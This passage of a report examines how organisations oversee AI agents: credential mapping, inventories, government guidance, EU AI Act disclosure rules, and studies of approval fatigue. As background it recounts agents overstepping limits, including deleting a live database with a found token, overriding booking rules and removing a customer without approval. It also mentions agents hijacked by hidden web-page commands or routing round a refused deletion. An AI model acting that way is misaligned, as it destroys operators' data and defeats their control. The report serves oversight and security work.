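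The map is based on the assumption that the agent will find and recognise every credential it can read, so it may overstate the immediate danger from a weak model. It also leaves out access through undiscovered software flaws, such as those in OpenAI's package store.

Tracing ten resources by hand might take an afternoon, but a company with thousands of accounts will need software, which some of the vendors behind the surveys sell. A small organisation could instead work backwards from the few resources whose loss would ruin it. The letting agency, for example, could have asked which credentials could delete its backups, where copies of those credentials were kept, and which agents could read them. It would have found the script on the shared drive without having to map everything else.

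### How the record goes out of date

The engineer's results are correct for the day of the test. Suppose the agency then gives the agent a tool for ordering spare parts. Whoever installs the tool will probably add the supplier's website to the inventory, but may not notice that the tool saves its password on the shared drive.

A change in somebody's job is easier to miss, because nobody changes the agent itself. If the office manager takes over supplier payments, her account may gain access to a finance folder that contains the bank key. The agent's token came from her account, so the agent could now open the folder too, and could reach the bank account without the organisation knowing. In Baron's survey, 23 percent of organisations said that an agent's access typically follows the permissions of the person who makes the request. Giving the agent its own account would prevent it from gaining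 access this way.

Changing the model does not change what an agent can reach, but the new model may use access that the old one did not use, so the agency needs to review any access it had tolerated that the agent does not need.

If the agency reviews its map every three months, a change at a random time will go unrecorded for about six weeks on average. A new trace after every change to a tool, account or model would update the map sooner, but it depends on people realising that a change affects an agent. The person who updates the office manager's permissions may never have heard of the repairs agent. Regular reviews are still necessary to catch changes that people don't report.

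Old agents cause a similar problem. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance's report on Token's survey, found that 59 percent of organisations clearly documented what their agents were for and 68 percent reviewed permissions. Only 21 percent had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19 percent were highly confident that they retired them fully. Lagonsin reports that organisations in Cequence's survey had paused indefinitely or abandoned 31 percent of their agent pilots, and that credentials from those pilots may still work, though the survey does not show how many do.

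To find agents missing from its inventory, an operator needs evidence from other sources, such as bills from model developers, login records and network traffic. If it searches only the places listed in its records, it can repeat the mistake that led Anthropic to miss a set of transcripts.

### What the government cyber agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published it on 1 May, a week after PocketOS lost its database. The law firm Crowell describes it as the first guidance from these five countries specifically on agents (*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic*, 2026).

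The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents and asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. Many organisations have already gone further. In SailPoint's survey, 53 percent of respondents said agents would have access to sensitive company information. The agencies seem to expect this, since they also recommend controls for "high stakes actions", which an organisation following their main advice would never let an agent take.

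On inventories, they recommend giving every agent its own identity, keeping a registry that links each identity to an approved role, and periodically comparing the registry with the agents actually running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry. This last measure is particularly useful because it exposes omissions. An unlisted agent normally keeps working unnoticed, but if systems refuse it, its owner soon complains and somebody adds it to the registry. The drawback is that a useful agent may stop working at a bad moment, and staff may respond by registering agents with more access than they need.

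The agencies also want operators to replace long-lived credentials with ones that expire when a job ends, and to log changes in permissions and audit them for drift. Temporary credentials protect an operator that has forgotten where its keys are. If the letting agency had used them, the key in the old backup script would have stopped working long before the agent found it.

The agencies recommend re-evaluating a system's capabilities with different tools, models and levels of access, and giving it little autonomy at first and increasing it gradually. They say people, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They also recommend a hazard analysis method that grew out of Leveson's work on accidents as failures of control, because many risks come from how the parts of an agent system interact.

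The guidance lists more than a hundred recommended practices. Apart from stressing least privilege, the agencies say little about which matter most, which makes the list hard to use for a company as small as PocketOS. They also do not explain how to search for credentials that an agent can read but was never given, although the penetration tests they recommend might reveal some.

The agencies give little evidence for their advice. They illustrate the risks with five invented scenarios, such as a purchasing agent whose excessive access lets an attacker approve payments, and refer readers to existing security frameworks. They cite no incident data or measurements of whether their recommendations reduce harm. They acknowledge that gaps in current methods of evaluating agents can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

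This matters less for least privilege, which needs little new evidence because its limits hold whichever model uses the credential. But the value of giving agents trust scores, or of having a second agent check the first one's tasks, depends on how well the scoring or the second agent works, and the agencies offer no results for either.

In August the Australian agency linked a real incident to the guidance, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). An AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval, and could not undo the removal. The incident matches the guidance's description of agents that reach a goal by an unintended shortcut. It is only one case, and it does not show whether the recommended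 controls would have prevented the agent's actions.

Crowell predicts that the guidance will raise compliance expectations, and advises organisations to build "defensible records" of how they reduce risk. More organisations may keep inventories as a result. But Knight Capital had to describe its risk controls, and doing so did not lead anyone to discover Power Peg. Keeping an inventory for legal purposes does not make it more likely to be accurate unless somebody also tests it from the agent's own server.

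## What developers tell deployers: the EU AI Act and published documentation

An engineer can test which services an agent can reach from her own server, but she can't learn from that test how the developer tested the agent, which failures the developer already knows about, or which model the agent will run on next month. A deployer depends on the developer to disclose these facts, either because it has to or because it chooses to.

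The European Union's AI Act contains detailed rules on what developers must tell deployers, but the rules most useful to a deployer do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest and will cover few ordinary office agents. The documentation that developers publish voluntarily has large gaps, which are widest for the agents that businesses connect to their own data.

### Which duties apply now

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties were scheduled to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed parts of the text and the timetable. A marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the Act as it now stands.

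The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. Others qualify because they are regulated products that need outside certification, or safety components of such products. Many medical devices belong to this group.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Developers and deployers | Since 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
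| Document general-purpose models for firms that build on them (Article 53) | Model developers | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and mark AI-generated content (Article 50) | Developers and deployers | Since 2 August 2026, with a few more months for marking by older systems |
| Write technical documentation and instructions for use, and design for human oversight (Articles 11, 13 and 14) | Developers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products |
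| Follow the instructions, assign competent people, monitor and keep logs (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same two dates |

The original *Article 113, EU AI Act* set the date for the rules on general-purpose models, and the amendment did not change it. Fines for breaking those rules became possible a year later, in August 2026. Cobalt, a law firm, stresses that the transparency duties in Article 50 apply despite the delay for high-risk systems. But those duties mainly protect the public, and a deployer learns little from them about what its agent can do.

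The European Union postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a fair reason, since a developer cannot easily show that it complies with an unfinished standard, but companies are deploying agents in the meantime.

If a developer sells the first copy of a high-risk system before the relevant date, the high-risk duties do not apply to that copy or to later ones until the design changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 without receiving instructions that meet the Act's standard. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing an agent's underlying model would arguably count as a significant change, but the amended text contains no test for this.

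Article 4, on AI literacy, covers every deployer, including a small firm with one email agent. It used to require developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. It now requires them to "take measures to support" the development of that literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU says that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular. Deployers probably lose little from the change, because nobody at PocketOS would have learned from a general AI course what the company's web domain token could delete.

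### What high-risk developers and their customers will have to do

Article 11 requires the developer of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before selling the system, and to keep the documentation up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The documentation is for national authorities and the bodies that certify products, and the article gives deployers no right to see it.

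Article 13 requires developers to give deployers instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy it achieved in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable situations, including misuse, in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Finally, they must explain the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

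Article 13 would have helped with some of the earlier failures. Epic gave hospitals an accuracy figure for its sepsis model, but Article 13 would arguably also have required the company to explain that the model's score rose after a doctor ordered antibiotics. A manual that omitted a function as important as MCAS could hardly meet the requirement for complete instructions, although the Act leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law.

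Article 14 requires the developer to supply the system in a form that enables the people supervising it to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Supervisors should also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The article qualifies all of this with "as appropriate and proportionate". It requires the developer only to make understanding possible, and nobody has to test whether a particular supervisor has understood.

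Article 26 gives part of that task to the deployer, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the instructions for use, and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. Without such reports, the developer may never learn how the system behaves in a particular customer's office.

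The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which may be too short. Anthropic found its January incident in August, when a deployer that kept logs for only six months could already have deleted the evidence.

### What model developers must tell the firms that build on them

Many vendors of agents build on a *general-purpose model*, one such as GPT or Claude that can do many different tasks. Article 53 requires the model's developer to document it for firms that intend to build it into their own AI systems. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and allow them to meet their own duties. It must cover, among other things, the tasks the model is meant for and how it can interact with outside software.

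Developers may still protect trade secrets, and most developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation rules. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The documentation goes to the vendor that builds the agent. A company that only uses the finished agent has no right to it under Article 53, and unless the agent is high-risk, Article 13 does not require the vendor to pass the information on. The vendor can therefore receive a warning about the model that the company never sees.

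The coding agents at PocketOS and AWS do not appear to have been high-risk either, so Articles 13 and 26 would not have applied to them. PocketOS lacked information about a hosting company's token, which the agent's developer could not have documented anyway. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system or model reaches the market, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions. This exemption would probably have covered at least some of the tests at Anthropic and OpenAI, where in any case the developer was also the operator.

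### A bought agent with access to mail and customer records

Suppose a boiler servicing company buys an agent from a software vendor, and the agent runs on a third company's model. The boiler company connects the agent to its mailbox and customer records so that it can answer enquiries and correct addresses.

An agent used like this is not high-risk under the Act. The boiler company has to support its staff's AI literacy, and the model's developer has to document the model for the vendor. The Act does not require anyone to give the boiler company the kind of instructions for use described in Article 13.

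The table shows how much would change if the agent were high-risk.

| Fact | Who can find it out | Would the Act require somebody to record it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor designed and tested the agent to do | The vendor | Yes, in the instructions for use |
| How often an email with hidden instructions makes the agent misbehave | The vendor, by testing | Probably, as a foreseeable risk |
| Which model the agent runs on this month | The vendor | Not clearly in the instructions for use |
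| What the login for the customer records opens | The boiler company | Not clearly |
| Whether old emails contain passwords | The boiler company, by searching | Not clearly |
| What the agent does with this mailbox and these records together | Nobody, until somebody tests the combination | Not clearly |

The vendor can document the agent as shipped. It can warn customers not to connect the agent through a manager's account, and Article 13 arguably requires it to, because an over-broad login is an easily foreseeable circumstance. But the vendor doesn't know that in 2023 an office assistant emailed herself the password for the payroll system. Only the boiler company can discover that, and the high-risk duties do not specifically require it to look.

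EU data protection law also applies to the customer records and requires the company to keep them secure. It doesn't specifically require a list of everything an agent's credentials give access to, so a company could complete its data protection paperwork without having traced the agent's access.

The last row of the table is the most awkward because the vendor does not have the company's data and the company cannot inspect the model. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* with HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build agents from templates. They call the finished agent a joint product of the platform and its business customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed.

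A vendor could close some of these gaps through its instructions, because Article 26 obliges deployers of high-risk systems to follow them. If the instructions required a separate account for the agent and a tested list of what that account can open, a customer would have a legal duty to make the list. Vendors might resist writing such instructions, since demanding instructions make a product harder to sell. The European Commission also has to issue guidelines on these articles, and could say in them that the articles cover what a system can access.

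If the boiler company let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be judging people's creditworthiness, which the Act lists as a high-risk purpose. Because it would have turned an ordinary agent into a high-risk one, the Act would treat the company as the provider, with all of a developer's duties.

A customer that turns a vendor's system into a high-risk one takes on a developer's duties, and would need the vendor's help to meet them. The amended Article 25 requires the original developer to supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly specified that customers must not make this change. Most vendors will presumably put that in their terms, and a customer who overlooks it could take on these duties without knowing the system as well as its developer does.

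### What developers publish about their agents

The best evidence on agents is the AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that could carry out complex tasks with little supervision, had a significant user base or developer, and could be used without programming. For each agent, they tried to fill in 45 fields from public sources, as of 31 December 2025. They did not test how the agents behaved. A second person checked every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct the results. Only 23 percent of the companies replied at all, and substantive comments covered only four of the 30 agents.

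The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or about one in six. Information was missing much more often in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and impact.

| Type of agent | Number | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
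| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Buyers can learn least about the safety of business agents, the ones a company would connect to its mail and customer records. Vendors of these agents tend to publish certificates of compliance with data security standards. A certificate can show that a vendor protects its own servers, but not how the agent behaves when an email contains misleading instructions. HubSpot, for example, reported that an outside firm had carried out a penetration test, but did not publish the method or the results.

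The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. They found published capability scores for nine. "None found" means only that the researchers found nothing public. The developer may still have run tests, and a large customer may receive more information under a confidentiality agreement, though a company the size of PocketOS probably would not.

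Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the rest run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish long reports on them. Staufer and colleagues warn that documentation of the model alone may falsely reassure buyers, because an agent's risks also depend on its tools, memory and degree of autonomy. A boiler company that read Anthropic's report on a Claude model would learn nothing about the software the vendor built around it.

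Some of the missing facts are basic. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that act on their own, including IBM's watsonx and HubSpot's Breeze, had none. Twelve agents either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a limit. The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to provide both a way to stop the system and automatic logs.

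Openness also varied widely between companies. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it in one. The index leaves out agents built for a single area of work, such as law, and tools used only inside a company, so it does not measure how well their developers document them.

Documentation of the underlying models seems to have become worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment, scores model developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The new edition changed some criteria and added companies, which may explain part of the fall.

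Companies generally described their evaluations of a model's capabilities and risks, but said less about their methods, whether outsiders had been involved, and whether test questions had also appeared in the training data. This last point matters to buyers because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being able to do the work. Such overlap is also hard to detect from outside.

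The researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, and all five ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, naming the worst performers will do little to make companies in the middle disclose more.

### What public buyers learn from vendors

A customer can also ask for information about an AI product. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when US cities, counties and states ask. Many of them use the GovAI FactSheet, a form written by a coalition of public agencies, with 23 open questions about a product's design, data, testing and intended use. More than 300 organisations have used the form.

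The researchers read 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from the public sector. The answers often lacked the detail about design, evaluation and governance that an agency would need to make a decision. Agencies wanted to use the form to assess risk, while vendors often treated it as marketing or as a harmless formality. The coalition mainly checks whether a vendor has answered every question, and leaves each agency to judge the quality of the answers.

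Two of the researchers with expertise in AI evaluation assessed the forms, because procurement staff may not have the technical knowledge to do it. A city's finance officer would therefore probably learn even less from them. The sample may also make the industry look better than it is, since it includes only vendors that were willing to complete a form. At least some agencies used to know even less. Kuehnert and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of records requests to 42 US agencies. The agencies consistently could not say what data their systems had been trained on or which facts about a person the systems used.

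Kuehnert and colleagues still found the form useful for starting a conversation, which can lead a vendor to disclose more later. They recommend combining it with demonstrations, tests or outside evaluation. This recommendation seems right, but following it takes staff time that small local governments rarely have.

Some AI products also reach public agencies without anyone asking questions about them. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes how subscriptions, donations and purchases too cheap to require review bring AI features into software an agency already uses. The Epic sepsis model reached hospitals in a similar way, as part of their records software. A questionnaire at the time of purchase cannot help if a later update adds the AI.

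### Why developers withhold detail

Vendors have several reasons for saying little, and some are better than others.

Security justifies some secrecy, because a precise description of an agent's safeguards and known weaknesses would help an attacker. Staufer and colleagues recognise this danger in their index, so they reported only information that was already public. But much of what a deployer needs to know would be of little use to an attacker, such as which permissions an agent requests, what it logs and how to switch it off. A vendor can also tell customers how often an attack succeeds without publishing the attack.

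Weaknesses that developers do not disclose rarely stay hidden for long either. In 2025 outside researchers found several ways to hijack Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, including through commands hidden in web pages. Serious attackers can presumably find such flaws too, in which case they know about weaknesses that customers do not.

*Fairness Theatre* reports that vendors also invoke trade secrets to protect their algorithms, training data and decision rules. This is a stronger reason to withhold training data, which a competitor could use, than to withhold a list of situations in which the product fails. A buyer with enough bargaining power can see more by signing a confidentiality agreement. Small buyers lack that power, so they depend on legal minimums such as Article 13.

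The study by Kuehnert and colleagues also identifies legal risk and uncertainty about how readers will interpret an answer. If a vendor documents a known failure, that record may be used against it in a lawsuit. Many completed FactSheets are public, so competitors can also read what a vendor tells a city. The study therefore suggests different documents for different audiences, and rewards for useful disclosure. In some cases, the EU has chosen penalties instead. Its 2026 amendment allows fines for developers that do not provide the information Article 25 requires.

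The last reason is that models change often. HubSpot's Breeze selects a model automatically, and nine of the agents in the index let customers choose between models from different developers. A careful description of an agent written in March may be wrong by May. This difficulty is a reason to date each document and announce changes, as software companies already do for other products.

Article 13 deals with this only in part. The instructions must describe changes the developer had planned when it first assessed the system, but it is not clear that it would have to announce every later change of model. The boiler company could ask for notice of these changes in its contract. It could also keep a few dozen old enquiries, with the names removed, and run them through each new version before connecting that version to the live mailbox.

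## Whether informing operators improves their oversight: the experiments

Even if the boiler company's vendor gave it test results, a list of known failures and notice of every change of model, somebody at the company would still have to use this information to catch a mistake. In experiments, people who learned where an AI system tends to fail sometimes made better decisions with it, but the gains were modest, and one kind of extra detail made a large error harder to spot.

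The evidence on agents comes mostly from surveys and is less encouraging. In a 2026 survey, 64 percent of developers often approved some of their coding agents' actions without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who did not.

### What a person needs in order to oversee a system

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. *Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, which someone with a broken stop button lacks. *Epistemic access* is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. *Self-control* includes being able to pay attention and carry out a decision, and a person lacks it if their job is so dull that any normal person's mind would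 wander. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk.

Documentation mainly helps operators understand the system and what it is doing, but they may still be unable to act on that knowledge. The pilots in the second 737 MAX crash had the procedure but very little time to use it.

The four conditions come from philosophical, legal and psychological analysis, and how much knowledge is "enough" depends on the system. They are still useful because an operator can check them one at a time, which is harder with the general demand for effective oversight in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Sterz and colleagues also list factors that probably help or hinder, and they expect only training to support all four conditions. Accountability could do either. A person who has to explain her decisions may pay more attention, but one who must file a report every time she overrules the system may stop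 overruling it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, adds that people need to see their contribution as meaningful.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, concludes that such policies assume abilities people lack, because the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the checks expected of them. He surveyed 41 documents, 23 of them laws or bills, that require or recommend this oversight. In a typical case, a judge sees a computer's risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. The policies can also do harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the junior employee who approved its output. That blame would often be unfair on Sterz and colleagues'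 account, since a person without the necessary knowledge or power is not morally responsible for the result.

Sterz and colleagues consider the research more mixed, and cite cases in which human operators caught automated systems' errors. Whoever is right, Green's remedy still applies: agencies should present evidence that their form of oversight works, and obtain public approval, before they use an algorithm. A company could apply the first requirement to its agents. If it relies on an engineer to approve an agent's commands, it could insert a harmless but clearly excessive request among the ordinary ones and see whether she notices.

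### Telling people where a system makes mistakes

The main experiments on what users know about an AI system predate today's agents. In these experiments, a system made classifications or predictions, and a person accepted or corrected each one.

People who work with such a system learn which answers to check. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that a more accurate version can make the person and system less accurate as a team if it makes mistakes where the old one did not. Suppose a clerk at the boiler company checks how an agent sorts 100 enquiries by urgency. The old version makes 20 mistakes, all in enquiries with photographs, so she sorts those herself. The new version handles photographs well but gets all 10 forwarded emails wrong, which she has not learned to check.

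| | Old version | New version, clerk not told | New version, clerk told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers by the agent alone | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Enquiries the clerk sorts herself | 20 with photographs, 18 right | 20 with photographs, 18 right | 10 forwarded, 9 right |
| Enquiries she leaves to the agent | 80, all right | 80, of which 70 right | 90, all right |
| Correct in total | 98 | 88 | 99 |

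A vendor that announced only the higher accuracy would leave out the new errors, which the clerk needs to know about. Bansal and colleagues found on three high-stakes classification tasks that the usual training methods did not produce updates compatible with what users had learned. They proposed penalising new errors during training, which lets a developer balance accuracy against compatibility.

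Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested what happens when people are told where an AI system often fails. They recruited 225 people online and gave each one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone and another saw an AI system's answers. A third group saw the answers plus a warning, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", whenever an item belonged to a type the system often got wrong. The researchers scripted the system's answers to include 8 mistakes in 30 items, 7 of them in two types of item it was weak on.

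| Task | Accuracy with AI and warnings, compared with no AI | Did people do better on the weak types than with AI alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | About 14 percentage points higher | No |
| Satellite images | No clear difference | No |
| Birds | About 8 percentage points higher | Yes for woodpeckers, no for wrens |

The group with warnings did not do significantly better overall on any of the tasks than the group that saw the AI's answers without warnings. With only about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

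The warnings helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people who had no AI, and the warning removed this loss. In the reviews task, the warnings did not help with the suspicious reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know what to do when they learned that the system was probably wrong. But a review is either genuine or fake, so participants would have been right four times in five if they had reversed the system's answer whenever the warning put its accuracy at 20 percent. They apparently did not realise this, although the warning gave them the information they needed.

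Their accuracy rose on the other reviews instead, where they seem to have relied more on the system because no warning appeared. That reliance was justified here because the researchers knew every type of review on which the system was weak. An operator with an incomplete list of known failures could trust the system too much in cases not on the list.

Participants also needed practice to benefit from the warnings. In the reviews task, the group with warnings began about as accurate as the group without them and improved over the 30 items. The two groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the system or how helpful they found it. A company that surveys staff about their trust in an agent would therefore learn little about whether documentation had changed how they use the agent.

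### How more detail can hide a mistake

A natural response is to show people more of how a system works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). The model used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants could see its formula, while others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone.

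People who could see the simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model, although they would have been more accurate if they had followed them more closely.

Seeing the formula also made it harder to correct a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not, even though the cause of the error was on their screen. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices. The effect was small. Seeing the formula accounted for about 1 percent of the variation between participants in the first experiment and 3 percent in the second, figures calculated here from the published test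 statistics.

The researchers think the detail overloaded people, and they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Their last two experiments support this. When participants estimated every price before seeing the model, those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the screen flagged a flat as unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

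A long log of an agent's reasoning might distract its operator in a similar way, though nobody in these experiments supervised an agent. If so, one line stating that a command affects the live database would help more than another page of explanation.

### How people approve agents' actions

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, change a file or use the internet. The user can approve or refuse each request, or turn the requests off. These choices let her influence what the agent does, provided she understands what she is approving.

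Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73 percent said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, while almost half of the interviewees said they understood it only partly or not at all. One interviewee understood "only observable things", such as the agent's output. The researchers did not test what either group knew, but the survey figure is probably too high, because an interview gives people more chance to notice what they cannot explain.

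The researchers asked 107 of the survey's respondents about permissions. Forty-eight percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

Almost all respondents (98 percent) were more willing to let an agent read than to let it do other things. This is sensible for most files, although the agent at PocketOS found its token by reading one. Sixty-two percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but a person who approves access to a folder may not know that it contains a key.

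In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 percent, and the difference could be due to chance.

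An agent can read a password or delete a backup without leaving a trace in the code it hands over, but only 20 percent of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions. Most would therefore have few records to search after an incident. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards, and they tended to approve more actions without close review. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were less careful than the rest about six of the seven types of action.

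These habits are self-reported, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of submissions, many because people had finished too quickly. Approval without close review is not always a mistake. An agent in a sealed test environment can do little damage, and some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees deliberately reviewed less closely there. But operators can be wrong about whether an environment is sealed, as Anthropic was.

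Approval requests are often hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the action would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. These reports cannot show how often approval fails, since people rarely report a request they rightly refused.

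Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Salerno and colleagues describe a more telling experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared approving each action, having a model review the actions, and writing rules in advance about acceptable consequences. The rules blocked fewer excessive actions than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and a person explicitly approved most of the excessive actions.

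### Whether awareness and training make people more careful

Wu and colleagues found that, of the 147 developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the 46 who knew of none. If ignorance of the danger were the main reason for careless approval, we would expect the developers who knew of such problems to be more careful.

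Learning about incidents presumably does not make people careless. Those who use agents most may both hear of more incidents and grow tired of approval requests. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but the adjustment may be incomplete. Alternatively, developers who approve requests freely may cause more incidents and so know of more. Whatever the explanation, the knowledge was general, so a developer who had heard that agents sometimes leak passwords still did not know which requests would do so.

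Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues think this may be because the comparison gives people something concrete to check, although cautious people may simply be more likely to inspect comparisons and review actions closely. Developers who consulted documentation when reviewing code were more likely to let an agent read secrets without a close look. This result doesn't show that reading documentation makes people more careful, or that it makes them careless.

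Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had encountered a system's errors during training became better at recognising them later. They also note, citing Green, that the benefits have been inconsistent. Neither survey tested training. Planting an excessive request would give staff this kind of training, as long as somebody told them afterwards what they had missed.

### When information helps

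The woodpecker warning worked under favourable conditions. It described a specific weakness, it appeared beside the relevant bird, and people were fairly good at telling woodpeckers apart without the AI. In the reviews task, people working alone were right only 56 percent of the time, so participants had no reliable judgment of their own to use instead. In the satellite image task, people working alone were already about 90 percent accurate, which left little room for improvement. Information about a system's failures therefore seems to help most when people have a better option than accepting its answer.

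A request to approve the deletion at PocketOS might have shown only a command and the volume's identifier. An engineer who believed the agent was working in the test copy could easily have approved it. If the request had shown that the command would delete the live database and its backups, almost anyone would have refused. But people may approve even a clear request without reading it if it arrives after fifty trivial ones, so an operator that wants the important requests read has to remove most of the others.

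*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes letting agents take low-risk actions automatically, asking a person who can see the evidence to confirm medium-risk ones, and requiring an independent check for the most dangerous. It is an opinion piece with no new data. The proposal also depends on someone sorting the actions correctly, and at PocketOS, reading a file would probably have counted as low-risk.

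Refusing a request may also achieve less than the person expects. If an engineer refuses one deletion command, the agent may look for another way to delete the same data. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action, and show more clearly whether an action can be undone.

The same fact can be much more useful if the operator learns it before an agent starts work. If the engineer at the letting agency learns in advance that the calendar token also opens the shared drive, she can replace the token once, and nobody has to stay alert afterwards. If she learns it from a request in the middle of a task, she has to make the right decision every time the agent asks. Developers seem to want protection that doesn't depend on staying alert. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half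 of the responses called for firm limits on agents, visibility into their actions or a way to undo those actions.

Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review can exist in name only when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Giving reviewers more information addresses only the lack of evidence, and can make the shortage of time worse. An employee who discovers that an agent has too much access, but cannot change its credentials, can only report the problem and rely on someone else to fix it.

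### From individuals to organisations

The experiments by Cabrera and Poursabzi-Sangdeh used online workers, who earned a few dollars at most and lost nothing if they were wrong. Engineers and nurses know their work better and have more reason to care, but they also have other things to do and may have to justify an interruption to a manager.

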